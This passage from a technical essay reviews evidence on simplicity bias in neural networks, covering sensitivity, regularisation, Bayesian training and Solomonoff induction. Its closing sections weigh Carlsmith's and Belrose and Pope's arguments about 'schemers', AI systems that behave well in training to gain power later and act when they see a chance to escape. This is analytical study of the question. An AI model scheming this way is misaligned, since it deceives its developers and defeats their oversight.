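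Das and colleagues explain the differences by how much regularisation builds up over training. For plain SGD, they measure this as roughly the number of steps times the squared learning rate, divided by the batch size. This quantity was 0.0007 for the first method. In another setting, where the quantity reached 4.7, the memory dropped sharply. Reaching 4.7 at the first method's rate would take nearly two million epochs, which would explain why 5,000 epochs made no difference. With a penalty on large weights, the quantity is the penalty's strength times the sum of the learning rates. Raising it from 0.94 to 4.7 cut the memory from 17.4 points to less than one.

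They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map. The experiment doesn't establish this, because changing σ_w in these networks probably hardly changes the prior. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread, so making a layer's initial weights 25 times larger has almost no effect on what it computes. It does affect training, because gradients shrink as the weights grow, and one step of plain SGD changes the weights by a proportion about 625 times smaller. Adam largely corrects for gradient size, which leaves a factor of about 25.

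The 26-point difference therefore comes from networks that start with nearly the same prior but train at very different effective speeds. Like the LeNet comparison by Peleg and Hein, it is good evidence that training settings can greatly affect generalisation when the prior stays the same. But the networks whose results no longer depend on σ_w still share an architecture, and any simplicity bias from that architecture could remain unchanged. Testing this would require networks whose prior depends on the weight scale, such as the tanh networks in the Boolean experiments, trained with Adam or weight decay.

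Das and colleagues also tested residual networks with 56 and 110 layers, whose memory under plain SGD was 24.2 and 20.4 points, respectively. At large weight scales, these deeper networks increasingly failed to fit even the training data. The study doesn't cover language models.

### Sensitivity after training

Sensitivity is again the usual measure of simplicity in trained transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues tracked it during training and found that it rose as transformers and LSTMs learned, both on Boolean functions and on practical tasks such as classifying the sentiment of text. On the Boolean functions, transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs even when both had almost no training error.

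*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) extends the sensitivity measure beyond Boolean inputs. It found that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter minima, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer a theoretical reason for the link between sensitivity and flatness. They considered moving a transformer's weights a tiny distance in a random direction and proved that, on long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

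average sensitivity / (2 × input length)

The theorem requires the network's width to be more than 12 times its depth, and it includes a small correction that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity, whose average sensitivity equals the input length, the bound stays at 1/2 however small the move, but for a function that copies the first bit, it falls towards zero as the input gets longer.

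A transformer that computes parity on long inputs must therefore occupy a very small region of parameter space. Because this is a property of the architecture, it is some of the best evidence that the low sensitivity of trained transformers comes partly from the parameter-function map. But the theorem applies in the limit as inputs grow longer. Hahn and Rofin also note that the effect disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps, as language models often do when they solve problems.

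In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of low sensitivity when inputs contain errors. They generated strings of bits, labelled them with a Boolean function, and then flipped some of the bits at random. They trained networks only on these corrupted strings and tested how well the networks predicted labels for uncorrupted ones.

Transformers did well when the target was the majority value of an odd number of bits. At modest error rates, a typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But majority and parity are special cases, because the best rule for damaged strings is the same as the rule for clean ones. For most functions, the two rules differ. For example, suppose a function returns 1 only if two bits are both 1, and each bit has a 32% chance of being flipped. If both bits read 1, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.68², or 46%, so the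 best guess is always 0.

On 3,200 randomly chosen functions of a few bits, transformers usually learned a rule close to the best one for damaged strings and then failed on clean ones. Simplicity bias need not explain most of this, since any learner that minimises its training error would tend to do the same. Peters and colleagues therefore built a "trap", a target function for which a much less sensitive function was about equally accurate on damaged strings. Transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the term had about the right strength. The LSTMs failed because they memorised the training examples.

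In *Sometimes less is more*, the task is to compute the parity of half of the input bits, and the network has to learn which half. Small GPT-style transformers handled wrong labels better than ordinary fully connected networks did, but they did worse on parities of many bits.

With clean labels and 16-bit inputs, both kinds of network learned the correct parity function from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. The study attributes this to simplicity bias, but the simplicity responsible can't be low sensitivity. Flipping a random input bit changes the parity of 8 of the 16 bits 50% of the time, as often as it changes the output of a random function. For a function that memorised the 8,000 labels and returned 0 for everything else, the output would change only about 11% of the time. The trained networks learned a function with a short description, even though less sensitive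 functions fit the same data.

### Why a preference after training may not come from the prior

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates two reasons why training might lead to one region of weights, A, more often than another, B:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

P is the probability that training ends in a region. Density is P divided by the probability that a random draw lands in that region. If region A has 1,000 times the volume of region B but a density 10,000 times lower, training ends in B ten times as often as in A, even though the prior favors A.

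Measurements on trained networks give only the combined result of the two terms, and local volume is an estimate of the first term alone. The strongest form of the volume hypothesis is that the second term depends only on the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent concentrates weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. They find a weaker version plausible, in which training reaches separate regions with equal training loss in proportion to their volume but does not sample evenly within each region.

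The data can also make a trained network look simple. In most film reviews, changing one word doesn't change whether the review is positive, so any accurate sentiment classifier will have low sensitivity, whatever its architecture.

Networks also tend to become more sensitive as they learn, so stopping training early produces simpler ones. In the noisy parity study, a transformer trained on 80,000 strings of 18 bits got only 50.6% of its own training examples right after 10,000 steps. With 100,000 steps it learned the parity perfectly, so the low accuracy at 10,000 steps does not show that it was unable to learn a complex function.

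Comparisons between architectures have similar problems. The transformers in that study had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks. They were also trained with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a lower learning rate, all of which can affect how simple the learned function is. According to the study, its results reflect these choices together with the architecture.

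Mingard and colleagues got better evidence from tanh networks by changing the prior while keeping the training method and data the same. Any difference in the results can't then be due to the data or the choice of optimiser, though it could still be due to the new prior's effect on the gradients.

### Tasks where a bias towards simplicity hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the activation function, starting from either a ReLU or a flat line. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. If a bias towards simple functions were ideal for a task, the algorithm should improve little on ReLUs.

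Complexity was measured by adding up how much the network's output rose and fell along straight lines between pairs of training examples. A function that jumps up and down scores higher than one that changes steadily.

On four standard image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the designed functions were hardly better than ReLUs. Starting from a ReLU, the algorithm produced a function very close to the widely used GELU. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers have settled by trial and error on designs that suit image classification.

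The result changed when the networks were given the same images but had to output the class as a number, for example 7.0 for a picture of a 7. ReLU networks were much less accurate at this, and the designed activation functions clearly improved their accuracy. More complex trained networks were also more accurate on this version of the task, but not on ordinary classification. The images and classes were identical, so whether a simplicity bias helps depends on the form of the output as well as the subject matter.

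They also tested 16 tabular datasets, which mix quantities such as prices with categories such as days of the week. A small change in such inputs can abruptly change the right answer. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with sharp cut-offs, but networks with designed activation functions matched them. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks were already close to it on some.

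In another test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed to counter this made the networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough training they drifted back to the digit.

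The largest gains were on arithmetic tasks of the kind that produce grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a designed activation function learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay before generalisation essentially disappeared. Across 22 such tasks, networks using a single activation function designed for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks.

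These results are good evidence that the architecture's bias persists in trained networks and that it can be wrong for the task. But complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy, because on the house-number images, networks with ReLUs and those with designed activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

All of these networks were small and fully connected. Teney and colleagues suggest that transformers may partly avoid the problem because their first layer looks up a separate list of numbers for each token. Two similar words can therefore start from very different values, even if the later layers are biased towards simple functions.

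## What the evidence supports about current AI systems

### "DNNs as a whole"

According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2025 Occam's razor paper, the paper's insights "hold for DNNs [deep neural networks] as a whole". The title of Mingard's post for a wider audience, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, also doesn't limit the claim to particular types of deep network. The experiments behind these statements varied the bias only in fully connected networks. Extending the result to all deep networks requires assuming that architecture and weight scale matter little.

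The evidence supports the claim that ReLU networks and several other popular designs favour simple functions at ordinary weight scales, but not all neural networks do. The main experiment by Mingard and colleagues depended on tanh networks whose simplicity bias weakened as their weights grew. Teney and colleagues tested many more designs and describe the complexity that an architecture favours as "not necessarily low". *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a forum post about how readers understood Mingard's summaries, warns that quotable takeaways from technical research are easy to misread out of context.

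According to the announcement, the bias "precisely counteracts" the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and slight deviations severely impair generalisation. A rough preference for simple functions in a large model would therefore not be enough to show that it has the same bias. Nobody has measured how fast the prior falls with complexity in a realistic image classifier or a language model.

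The announcement describes a convolutional network that greatly sped up flow simulations after training on fluid-dynamics data, although it could also have fitted the data with countless functions that violate the equations of fluid flow. The announcement treats such successes as a sign that the simplicity bias mirrors something deep about nature, but this one could be due to the network's built-in symmetry, to a general preference for simple functions, or to both. A convolutional network handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears, and the laws of fluid flow are also the same everywhere. The announcement itself lists built-in symmetry as a further source of bias.

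The paper's claims about large models are more cautious. Mingard and colleagues think "optimizer-induced inductive biases" are probably behind much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4. They add that the initial bias may also be important in these systems, citing experiments on random transformers by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The announcement mentions neither GPT-4 nor the optimiser's contribution.

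### Why networks generalise at all

Mingard and colleagues reply to many of these objections by saying that they were asking a different question. Their "1st-order question" is why models with enough capacity to memorise their data generalise at all. The statistician Leo Breiman raised a version of it in 1995, when he asked why neural networks with too many parameters don't overfit. Their "2nd-order question" is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. Better architectures, tuning and altered copies of the training data can all help a great deal, but they improve a network that, according to classical theory, should generalise poorly.

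In the experiment with sixteen handwritten digits, guessing gave 50% accuracy, random networks that fit the data reached about 83%, and well-initialised SGD gained a further 13 points. Defenders hold that the prior explains the rise from 50% to about 83% and that the further gain from SGD is secondary.

This fairly answers the objection that training settings affect accuracy, but it also means that the theory explains little about the differences between good models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same architecture, and GPT-3 is far more capable mainly because OpenAI made it larger and trained it on more text. A shared preference for simple functions is unlikely to explain that difference.

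### How language models are trained

Even the first-order question has to be posed differently for language models. In the Boolean experiments, a single training error rules out a function, and training stops when the network first gets every example right. Only the prior then determines which of the remaining functions are more likely.

Developers train a language model in several stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of which it sees only once or a few times. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

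Pre-training never reaches zero loss. Bayes' rule still applies, but a poor fit now lowers a function's probability instead of ruling it out:

P(f|S) ∝ P(f) · e^(−m·L(f))

Here m is the number of training tokens and L(f) is the function's average loss per token, in nats. Suppose two functions differ in loss by 0.001 nats. Over 15 trillion tokens, the better one gains a factor of e^(15 billion), or about 2^(22 billion). With a slope of 1, the prior could reverse this only if the worse function's description were at least 22 billion bits shorter. That is possible in a model with 8 billion weights, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. But the prior would matter most between functions that fit the text almost equally well.

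These are the sizes of a real model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per weight. With that much data, it is unclear how much of Breiman's puzzle is left. A model that takes up N bits can express at most 2^N functions, and a standard bound then limits the difference between its error rates on training data and on new data of the same kind to about

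√(N · ln 2 / 2m)

If every token counts as an independent example, the formula gives about 5 percentage points for next-token guesses, without any simplicity bias. But tokens from the same document are not independent. If each 1,000-token document counts as one example, the formula gives more than 100 points, and the guarantee is useless. The correct figure is probably between these two.

Fine-tuning raises the original puzzle again, because a model with billions of weights may learn from only thousands of examples. But fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights rather than random ones, so the relevant prior is a distribution over functions close to the pre-trained model. Experiments on random networks provide very little evidence about that prior. For example, a model fine-tuned on instructions in English can often follow instructions in other languages, presumably because it learned during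 pre-training how the languages relate.

Reinforcement learning is further removed still, because there is no fixed list of inputs with correct labels. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on whether AI systems will learn to deceive their developers, Belrose and Pope point out that a common form of it is also a kind of Bayesian inference. This form penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

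π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the earlier model gave two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a reward advantage of 2.2β for the less likely one makes them equally likely. People call π₀ a prior too, but it is a distribution over answers from one trained model. P(f) is a distribution over functions from random weights.

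The evidence linking the prior to trained networks also comes from a narrower setting. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling on classifiers that had just reached zero training error. Co-author Joar Skalse summarised the research in a 2020 forum post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. One commenter wondered whether the result would scale, since gradient descent might look less like random search the longer it runs. Nobody has settled this for the long training runs used for current language models.

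### Compression and Solomonoff induction

A more ambitious idea is that language models work because their prior resembles an ideal one. Mingard and colleagues suggest, as a direction to explore, that there "may be fruitful links between simplicity bias, Solomonoff induction, and compression", with language models as a recent example. A stronger claim is that language models approximate Solomonoff induction *because* random weights favour simple functions.

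Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. A program of k bits starts with a weight of 2^(−k). The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. No computer can carry this out in full, but if a program of k bits generates the data, the method is guaranteed to need at most about k bits more to encode the data than someone who knew the program from the start.

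Trained language models compress text well, but this is not evidence of a special prior. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which it assigned probability p. An untrained GPT-2 spreads its probability almost evenly over 50,257 tokens and uses about 15.6 bits per token, while a trained model with a loss of 3 nats per token uses about 4.3. The pre-training loss is the length of this code in different units, so training improves compression directly. A model could therefore become a good compressor from any starting distribution that lets it learn.

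A more informative test would start at the beginning of training, record the model's loss in bits on each new batch of text just before it trains on that batch, and add up the results. For an exact Bayesian learner, the total is −log₂ P(S), where P(S) is the probability that the prior gave to the whole training text. For a real language model, the total reflects both the prior and the optimiser. Separating their effects would require knowing how closely gradient descent follows the posterior, which is disputed.

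The guarantee for Solomonoff induction also requires every simple function to have a reasonably high prior, which the simplicity-bias bound doesn't ensure because it is only an upper limit. In the comments on his post, Skalse conceded that some functions with short descriptions take up little of a network's weight space. One is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If a fully connected network is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones, whose last bit is always 1, it fails to copy even numbers reliably. Skalse attributes this to the lack of a simple representation of "each output equals the matching input" in such a network. He gives recognizing palindromes as another example.

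Such a gap can greatly increase the evidence needed to learn a rule. Suppose a rule has a 100-bit description, but a network's prior gives it a probability of 2^(−10,000). Solomonoff induction would need about 100 bits of evidence to find the rule, while a Bayesian learner with the network's prior might need 10,000. Transformers may have fewer gaps of this kind than fully connected networks, or different ones. The evidence from untrained GPT-2 doesn't settle this, because it concerns the simplicity of the generated text, not of the function the network computes.

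### Simple goals and scheming

In AI safety, simplicity comes up in arguments about what a trained system will want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) relies mostly on a counting argument: many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals would lead it to behave well when pursued for their own sake. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys".

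In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith considers a related argument that depends partly on random networks. A non-schemer needs a goal close to what training rewards, such as being helpful and honest. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps it survive to pursue that goal. So if training favours simple goals, there are more simple goals it could produce in a schemer than in a non-schemer.

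Carlsmith gives two reasons why training might favour simplicity. The first is that a simple algorithm uses fewer weights, which leaves more of them free to improve performance. He finds this reason more convincing, and it doesn't depend on what random networks do. The second comes from the work of Mingard and colleagues, about which he writes, "I haven't investigated this in any depth." He suspects that their theoretical bound is close to trivial, because likely functions always have short codes for anyone who already knows the distribution. He considers their Boolean experiment more substantive because its measure of complexity was defined independently of the network.

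Carlsmith then estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its training, whatever its goal, so a simpler goal only reduces the information needed to specify which concept the goal refers to. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal would need at most about 50 fewer weights in a model with a trillion, or one in 20 billion. He concludes that the advantage may be very small.

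That conclusion follows if simplicity matters because it frees up weights, but not if it matters because of the random-network prior. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), a function that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50, or about 10^15, times more probable. A 50-bit difference can therefore be decisive under this prior even if it frees up a negligible number of weights.

Other differences could easily outweigh 50 bits. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra machinery, for example to work out when to stop cooperating, and this could take more bits than the simpler goal saves. A difference in loss of about 2 × 10^−12 nats per token would also be enough, because it adds up to 50 bits over 15 trillion tokens. In a model with billions of weights, gradient descent could easily favour one region over another by far more than a factor of 10^15. The evidence from random networks doesn't show which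 way these differences go.

Even a perfect Occam's razor wouldn't usually produce the simplest possible goal. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" to stand for that goal and doubts that training on an unrelated task would lead to it. The flat prior over complexity supports his doubt. If the 2^50 goals were spread over 50 equally likely levels of complexity, with one goal at the lowest level, that goal would come up one time in fifty.

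### What a weighted count would show

Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments altogether. They make a parallel argument about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers on other sums. From a count of functions, one would expect the network to fail on new sums, but networks trained on this task do generalise. They conclude that the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to what training produces, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

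The Boolean experiments support the objection to counting functions as if they were equally likely, but they also suggest how to repair the argument. Commenters on the essay replied that one should count weight settings instead. Simple functions have more settings, so counting them leads to the prediction that the network will learn to add. The safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both favored a corrected argument about goals, which would have to show that settings with unwanted goals take up more of the weight space than settings with the intended one. Nobody has measured this, and nobody knows how to identify all the settings that share a goal.

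Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights, and cited an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. This looks like a helpful simplicity bias. Defenders of the counting argument answer that the game agent couldn't plan to deceive anyone. A capable schemer would also collect the coin in every training episode, so moving the coin wouldn't expose it.

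Belrose and Pope offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can return a constant on every unseen input, which seems simpler than adding. This parody is weaker because the network must still store its training examples. Listing the 992 pairs of numbers and their sums takes about 32,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. A schemer doesn't need such a list, because it can work out the behaviour that training rewards, as an honest model does.

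They also argue that the biases of real networks count against scheming, because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. There is good evidence for this bias in small random networks, but training makes networks more sensitive to changes in their inputs. Language models already respond very differently to questions that differ by one word, such as "not". A sign of a real chance to escape might also change the text only slightly but greatly change the model's internal representation of its situation. The bias could make scheming less likely, but the experiments don't show by how much.

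### Functions, algorithms and goals

In his post, Skalse calls this research "very relevant for AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One reason he gives is the risk of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own search for ways to reach some objective. Mesa-optimisation happens inside the network, but the experiments measured only the network's outputs.

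*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* explains that the program whose length defines a function's Kolmogorov complexity is hypothetical, and that the network may work in an entirely different way. One network could add four-digit numbers by carrying digits, while another could look up each answer in a table. If both are always right, they compute the same function, with the same complexity. P(f) counts the weight settings for both methods together, so it doesn't show which method is more common. None of the Boolean experiments measured simplicity in Hubinger's sense, which Carlsmith describes as the length of the code for the algorithm that the weights implement.

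Goals are harder still to infer from outputs. An honest model and a schemer could give the same answers on every training input and differ only when the schemer sees a chance to gain power. Their complete functions differ, so they could in principle have different prior probabilities. But the image experiments defined a function by its labels on a fixed sample, so the two models would count as the same function if the sample contained no such chance.

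A simple goal can also require a complicated function. The aim of chess takes one sentence to state, and a short program could in principle find perfect moves by searching every possible continuation. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. A network has to compute its move in a limited number of steps, so it relies on many learned patterns, which make its function much more complex than its goal. The bias towards simplicity applies to the function, so it could count against a network that pursues a simple goal well.
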